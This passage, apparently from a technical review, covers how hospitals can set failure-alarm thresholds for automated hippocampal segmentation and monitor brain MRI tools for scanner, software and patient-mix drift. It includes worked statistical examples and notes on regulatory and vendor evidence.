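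The closest brain study here is *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues, 2026). It combined InnerEye, FastSurfer and the epilepsy tool HIPPOSEG, and used the entropy of the averaged probabilities as the alarm. These tools differ in design and training population, so they should be less likely than five copies of one network to make the same errors.

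The test covered 30 people from ADNI, 21 from a memory clinic and eight with epilepsy, all with manual outlines. The researchers set a separate threshold for each group using 30% of the hippocampi and tested it on the rest. When failure was defined as a Dice below 0.82, entropy detected 91.7% of failures with a precision of 44.2%. It flagged about 35% of hippocampi, which is a lot to review.

These figures imply that the test included only about 14 failures. The results from Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues are encouraging for altered anatomy, but the main question about lesions remains open because the patients had shrunken hippocampi rather than strokes or tumours.

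### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a hospital segments 2,000 scans a year and 100 of the segmentations fail. This 5% failure rate is realistic. In *Automated FreeSurfer segmentation and visual quality control in 10,000 MRI scans*, raters judged that 5.4% of 10,400 segmentations from a memory clinic had failed.

In a set of 2,000 segmentations, 100 of which failed, a detector catches 75 of the failures and wrongly flags 95 (5%) of the 1,900 good segmentations. Of its 170 alarms, 44% are correct. If reviewers check only the flagged scans, 25 failures remain among the other 1,830, a failure rate of 1.4%, compared with 5% across the full set.

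The hospital can move the threshold. The strict and loose settings below are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

| Setting | Failures caught | False alarms | Total alarms | Alarms that are correct | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 19 | 69 | 72% | 50 |
| Middle | 75 | 95 | 170 | 44% | 25 |
| Loose | 90 | 380 | 470 | 19% | 10 |

The best alarm threshold depends on how much harm a missed failure does compared with the work of one review. If one missed failure is as bad as $m$ reviews, the best threshold minimises the number of reviews plus $m$ times the number of missed failures. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure they review.

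| Cost of a miss ($m$) | No reviews | Strict | Middle | Loose | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | **169** | 220 | 490 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 569 | **420** | 570 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 2,569 | 1,420 | **970** | 2,000 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 10,069 | 5,170 | 2,470 | **2,000** |

Moving from the middle to the loose setting adds 300 reviews and catches 15 more failures, so it is worthwhile if missing one failure is worse than doing 20 more reviews. A research group averaging thousands of volumes might accept the strict setting. For radiotherapy planning, where an error could expose healthy tissue to radiation, someone should probably check every scan.

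Standard formulas for choosing a threshold don't take this into account. Bennett and colleagues used Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false alarm rate. It is 0.70 for both the middle and loose settings, although the loose one raises nearly three times as many alarms. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision. It is highest for the strict setting, which misses half the failures, at 0.59, compared with 0.56 for the middle setting and 0.32 for the loose one.

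The time a review takes also depends on how quickly the reviewer finds the error. *QCResUNet* (2024) describes a network that predicts where a tumour segmentation is wrong. Its error maps overlapped with the true errors more than twice as well as maps based on uncertainty. But an error map needs its own threshold, because error scores alone do not specify how much of an image to show a reviewer or what share of errors would remain unseen (*Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, 2026).

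Setting the threshold requires local scans with lesions, because overall sensitivity can hide poor detection of failures beside lesions. Suppose 60 of the hospital's 100 failures come from movement or cut-off scans and 40 occur beside lesions. The detector catches 57 of the first group and 18 of the second, again 75 in total. Testing only on patients without lesions would have given a sensitivity of 95%, even though the detector misses 22 of the 40 failures beside lesions.

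A random sample may contain too few failures to measure the detector's sensitivity precisely. At a failure rate of 5%, 400 scans contain about 20 failures. If the detector catches 15 of them, its true sensitivity could be between about 51% and 91%. The hospital can add scans with strokes, tumours and surgical cavities, but it must then correct for the unusual mix when estimating the number of alarms. If lesions appear in 40% of the sample but only 20% of the hospital's patients, each scan with a lesion should have a weight of 1/2 and each other scan a weight of 4/3.

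Staff need to judge both flagged and unflagged segmentations, because the unflagged ones include the failures the alarm missed. They should also set the threshold using one group of patients and measure its performance on another.

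## Monitoring a hospital's scans once the tool is in use

Scan-level distance scores and alarms on individual segmentations can both miss a change that affects every scan slightly. Suppose hippocampal volumes at a hospital average 3.5 cm³, with a standard deviation of 0.4 cm³, and a scanner upgrade lowers every measurement by 0.1 cm³. A patient whose hippocampus now measures 3.4 cm³ looks ordinary. The change shows up only when the hospital compares many scans from before the upgrade with many from after it.

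### Comparing two windows of scans

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes this kind of monitoring as comparing a recent window of data with a reference window and raising an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. The reference window should contain scans like those the hospital used to test the tool.

The simplest comparison is between two averages. With $n$ patients in each window and a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of the difference is

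$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With 50 patients per window, the standard error is 0.08 cm³, so a drop of 0.1 cm³ could easily be chance. With 200 patients, the standard error is 0.04 cm³, and a difference of at least 0.1 cm³ would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

Comparing averages misses some changes, such as a wider spread around the same mean. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of one measurement, such as volume, between two windows. It calculates the share of patients below each possible volume in each window, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. With 200 patients per window, a gap above about 0.14 is significant at the 5% level.

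Images need a test that handles many features at once. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a similarity $k$ between two feature vectors, which is 1 for identical scans and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(r,r')} + \overline{k(q,q')} - 2\,\overline{k(r,q)}$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are different scans from the reference window, $q$ and $q'$ are different scans from the recent one, and each bar denotes an average over pairs. If the average similarity is 0.60 within the reference window, 0.62 within the recent window and 0.58 between them, the result is 0.06. To find out whether 0.06 is large, the software shuffles the scans between the windows 999 times and recalculates the value each time. If 12 of the shuffles give 0.06 or more, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013.

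A classifier can also be used to compare the two windows. The software trains it on part of both windows to tell old scans from recent ones, then tests it on the rest. If it sorts 120 of 200 held-out scans correctly, when guessing would average 100, the windows almost certainly differ. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, decided against this approach because each new window needs a newly trained classifier. Retraining is less of a burden for a hospital that runs the test four times a year.

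### Window size and false alarms

Larger windows reveal smaller changes but take longer to fill. A hospital with 2,000 scans a year needs three months to collect 500. A change on only one scanner is also harder to detect in the hospital's average. If the upgraded scanner produces a tenth of the scans, the drop of 0.1 cm³ lowers that average by only 0.01 cm³, so each scanner needs its own comparison.

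Repeated testing produces false alarms. A hospital that runs one independent test a week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Testing ten measurements every month makes 120 tests a year, so each p-value would have to be about 0.0004 or lower to raise an alarm. A permutation test with 999 shuffles can't produce a p-value below 0.001, so the hospital would need at least 2,399 shuffles.

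Such a strict threshold also misses real changes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to newer procedures that limit the share of alarms that are false and adjust the threshold as results come in.

Several scans of the same patient can also cause false alarms, because they resemble one another. In mammography, Roschewitz and colleagues therefore kept the four images from each examination together when they shuffled. A multiple sclerosis clinic that scans the same people every year should keep each patient's scans together, or use one scan per patient.

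### A new scanner or new patients

The same fall in the average can have different causes, and they call for different responses. In this invented example, memory clinic patients have smaller hippocampi than other patients:

| Situation | Memory clinic mean | Other patients' mean | Share from memory clinic | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference window | 3.00 cm³ | 3.60 cm³ | 20% | 3.48 cm³ |
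| More memory clinic patients | 3.00 cm³ | 3.60 cm³ | 40% | 3.36 cm³ |
| New scanner | 2.88 cm³ | 3.48 cm³ | 20% | 3.36 cm³ |

The overall mean falls by 0.12 cm³ in both cases, but only the new scanner lowers the mean within each diagnostic group. Splitting the volumes by diagnosis and scanner therefore distinguishes the two explanations, unless the patient mix and the scanner changed together, for instance because the new scanner is in the memory clinic. In that case, the hospital has to scan some people on both machines to tell the explanations apart.

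Roschewitz and colleagues automated part of this diagnosis for networks that classify images. They distinguish a change in how common the disease is (prevalence shift) from a change in the images themselves (covariate shift), which may come from the scanner or the patients. Their method works as follows:

1. The software compares the network's output probabilities in the two windows with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. It also compares image features with MMD, using a general-purpose network that learned from unlabelled photographs.
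2. If either comparison shows a significant difference after correction for multiple tests, the software estimates from the outputs how common the disease is in the recent window.
3. It resamples the reference window to match. If strokes have risen from 10% to 20% of scans, it draws a reference sample in which 20% show strokes.
4. It compares the features again. If the difference has disappeared, the software reports a prevalence shift.
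5. If the difference remains, the images have changed. The software then checks the outputs. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, it reports both kinds of shift, and otherwise only a covariate shift.

The method needs to compare both outputs and features. On 1,000 chest X-rays, comparing outputs detected every prevalence shift and 75% of scanner changes, but only 5% of changes in the proportion of women. Comparing features detected all changes in scanner and in the proportion of women, but only 65% of prevalence shifts. Using both brought the average detection rate close to 100%.

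Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on windows of 500 chest X-rays, 500 retinal photographs or 250 mammography examinations. It correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of covariate shifts and 75% of mixed shifts. The lower figure for mixed shifts may arise because the estimate in step 2 depends on the classifier staying accurate, which is doubtful once the images have changed. A reviewer of the paper made the related objection that, without labels, a change in outputs may mean either that disease has become more common or that the network performs poorly on the new images.

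None of these tests involved brain MRI or segmentation. A network that labels anatomy doesn't output a probability of disease for the whole scan, so a hospital would have to take the diagnosis from the patient's record or train a separate classifier. The method also can't distinguish a new scanner from a change in the patients' age or sex. A log of scanners and patients can, but Roschewitz and colleagues point out that a log reveals only changes in what someone recorded. If nobody logged a replaced head coil, the change would appear only in the images.

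### Shifts that do no harm

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) showed that a monitor can raise an alarm over a change that has no effect on the network's output. The study used two chest X-ray networks that describe each image with 1,024 features and calculate each diagnosis score as a weighted sum of them. Some changes to the features cancel out in such a sum. For example, if a score is $2a + b$, raising $a$ by 1 and lowering $b$ by 2 leaves the score the same.

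The researchers made six changes of this kind. A monitor that tracked the features detected all six, while one that tracked the scores detected none. They then altered the images in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and changes in brightness. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these conditions and the score monitor in 52%.

Changes in the average output probability best indicated how much less accurate the probabilities had become. Feature monitoring better predicted the loss of ability to rank patients by risk, so the choice of monitor depends on which of these losses matters more. Neither network had met the quality standard that the researchers set in advance for these images, so the experiment shows what the monitors respond to but gives little evidence of how well they would protect patients.

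Monitors can detect a change in real hospital data while overall performance stays the same. Badea and colleagues cite *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) as evidence of this in chest X-rays. In brain MRI, a new protocol that includes more of the neck would change whole-image features but might not affect the hippocampal labels.

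### Testing for harm without labels

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a test designed to react only to harmful changes. The test is based on the idea that plausible versions of a network disagree more on data that the network handles badly.

One monitoring method uses a classifier whose last layer represents a range of plausible scores instead of a single set. After training, the software draws a batch of familiar cases and many alternative sets of predictions, measures how often each set disagrees with the network's usual predictions, and records the highest disagreement rate. It repeats this for many batches. In use, the software calculates the same maximum for each new batch and raises an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded values. If that threshold were 14%, a batch of 50 patients would trigger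 an alarm if one set of predictions differed from the usual ones for 11 patients (22%).

The table gives the share of harmful shifts detected, with the tests set to allow about 10% false alarms. Detectron is an older disagreement method that retrains networks for each test and needs the original training data.

| Data | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 50 cases | Output comparison, 50 cases |
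|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 38% | 69% | 82% | 46% |
| Everyday photographs | 40% | 74% | 83% | 12% |
| Lymph node slides | 89% | 99% | 96% | 87% |

D3M's results varied widely between runs. On the heart disease records, the standard deviation was 33 percentage points with 50 cases, so a single hospital could get much worse results than the average.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records with a network that predicts death within 14 days. Over several years the patient data changed but accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained the network on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, accuracy fell clearly and D3M detected the change.

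A hospital can't add D3M to a finished segmentation product, because its special last layer has to be present during training. A hospital with access to an ensemble could use the same idea by recording the average pairwise Dice of many batches of familiar scans and investigating any new batch that falls below nearly all of them. These studies have not shown that this works for brain anatomy, and it would still miss errors that all the networks share.

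### How far scanners and software move brain volumes

*Benchmarking the Reproducibility of Brain MRI Segmentation Across Scanners and Time* includes a 17-year series of scans of one healthy man, aged 29 at the first and 46 at the last. FastSurfer's estimates of his hippocampus and amygdala volumes rose slightly over that period, with time accounting for 12% to 26% of the variation. These structures don't normally grow at that age, so changes in scanners and protocols are a likelier explanation, though the analysis did not separate the possible causes. The paper is inconsistent about whether FastSurfer or SynthSeg gave the larger hippocampal volume, but the gap is similar either way.

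A second dataset contains scans of volunteers who travelled between sites. In one volunteer, FastSurfer measured the left hippocampus at 4.42 to 4.44 cm³ on five consecutive days on the same scanner. On other scanners, its measurements ranged from 4.16 to 4.53 cm³, with a standard deviation of 0.10 cm³. With that much variation, measurements of an unchanged hippocampus on two different scanners could easily differ by 0.28 cm³, or 6%. A memory clinic that changed scanners between visits might mistake this difference for disease.

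These figures come from one person, so a hospital should measure the effect on its own machines. Scanning the same volunteers before and after a change requires far fewer people than comparing different patients. Even if the difference between the two scanners varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.14 cm³, scanning ten volunteers on both would estimate the average offset about as precisely as scanning 160 patients in each window.

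Changing the software can shift measured volumes more than changing the scanner. In October 2026, Šišić and colleagues compared six volumetry pipelines in about 20 healthy people, about 20 with multiple sclerosis and 50 with Alzheimer's disease or early impairment due to it. In the healthy group, grey matter volumes from CAT12 and SIENAX differed by 6.6% of the volume inside the skull, or about 99 cm³ if that volume is 1.5 litres. Hippocampal volumes from FastSurfer and CAT12 differed by 0.11% of the same volume, or 1.65 cm³. Part of these differences comes from how the pipelines define the structures.

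The pipelines agreed more closely on changes over time. When the researchers expressed each volume relative to the person's first scan, the pipelines showed broadly similar trends, but they still differed in how much change they measured in some structures, especially in Alzheimer's disease. A hospital that switches software should therefore reprocess each patient's old scans before calculating any change.

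Some pipelines can also process all of a patient's scans together to reduce random variation. With FreeSurfer 7.2, this cut the expected difference between two measurements of a stable person's hippocampus from 0.026% to 0.010% of skull volume, or from about 0.39 to 0.15 cm³. But with CAT12, the expected difference for the thalamus rose by half.

### A monitoring routine

A hospital can put these methods together without building much new software:

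1. **Log every scan.** Record the scanner and its software version, the head coil, the sequence and its settings, the version of the segmentation tool, the diagnosis or reason for referral, and any crash.
2. **Track results by group.** Each month, plot volumes, quality scores, crashes and alarms separately for each diagnosis and scanner. Plot the number of patients in each group too, because a change in the mix can shift the totals.
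3. **Review a random sample.** Experts should check segmentations that raised no alarm as well as those that did, and pay particular attention to the tissue beside lesions.
4. **Retest after every upgrade.** Keep the traced patient scans from the acceptance test, and run the old and new versions of the tool on them. For a scanner upgrade, stored scans are no use, so rescan volunteers and check new patients' segmentations.
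5. **Agree on the response in advance.** Name the person who investigates an alarm and the size of error at which the hospital stops using the tool for a group of patients.

Dolin and colleagues recommend separate tests for a change in the data and for a fall in performance. The random review supplies the expert judgements for the performance test, but small samples reliably detect only large falls. If 5% of segmentations normally fail, a hospital that reviews 60 scans a quarter might raise an alarm at seven or more failures, which would happen by chance in about 3% of quarters. In a given quarter, this rule would have only a 39% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate to 10%, but a 97% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. As with the alarm threshold, the sample should include extra patients with lesions.

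Before relying on the statistical alarms, the hospital can test them on old scans from a period with a known scanner upgrade. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a 2024 study of retinal images, recommends testing on past shifts before live use.

### What makers have to do and what they publish

According to the same retinal study, the EU's Medical Device Regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for surveillance after a product goes on sale. Dolin and colleagues report that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) emphasises continued monitoring of real-world performance, and they cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for it. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (2026), a non-binding review by researchers at the UK regulator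 and several British institutions, examines how to judge when drift amounts to a significant change.

These papers describe the rules secondhand and do not establish what a hospital itself must do, so the hospital needs the regulators' current texts. It should also read the product's intended-use statement and ask the maker in writing whether the intended use covers patients with strokes, tumours or surgical cavities.

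Regulatory clearance alone is weak evidence of accuracy on patients with lesions. *Commercial volumetric MRI reporting tools in multiple sclerosis* (Mendelsohn, Pemberton and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten companies whose tools measure brain and lesion volumes, all with European or US clearance. Of the 38 relevant publications it found, 30 covered technical performance (such as agreement with manual outlines), seven covered clinical validation, and one simulated the economic effects of using a tool. Three companies had no qualifying study, and only one had tested its tool with clinicians as users.

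Most of the clinical studies correlated the measurements with disability scores. Such a correlation can exist even if the tool mislabels tissue around lesions, because patients with more disability tend to have more brain shrinkage. Eight of the companies filled lesions automatically or used deep learning that they said made filling unnecessary. A buyer should ask for evidence that deep learning makes filling unnecessary.

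The review included only studies of multiple sclerosis and healthy people, so it can't show whether the companies had evidence for other lesions. The target conditions listed for one tool, mdbrain, included brain tumours, but the studies of it in the review concerned multiple sclerosis lesions and varied input scans. All ten companies said they were conducting further validation, so a buyer should ask what they have published since 2022.

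Makers also differed in how they dealt with scanners. Two advised comparing a patient's scans over time only if they came from the same scanner and protocol. Another, jung diagnostics, set up its tool with 30 healthy scans from each scanner. If hippocampal volume has a standard deviation of 0.4 cm³ between people, the average of 30 scans has a 95% margin of error of about 0.14 cm³, or 4%, though adjusting for age and head size would narrow this. These healthy scans can reveal a large scanner offset, but not errors around a lesion.
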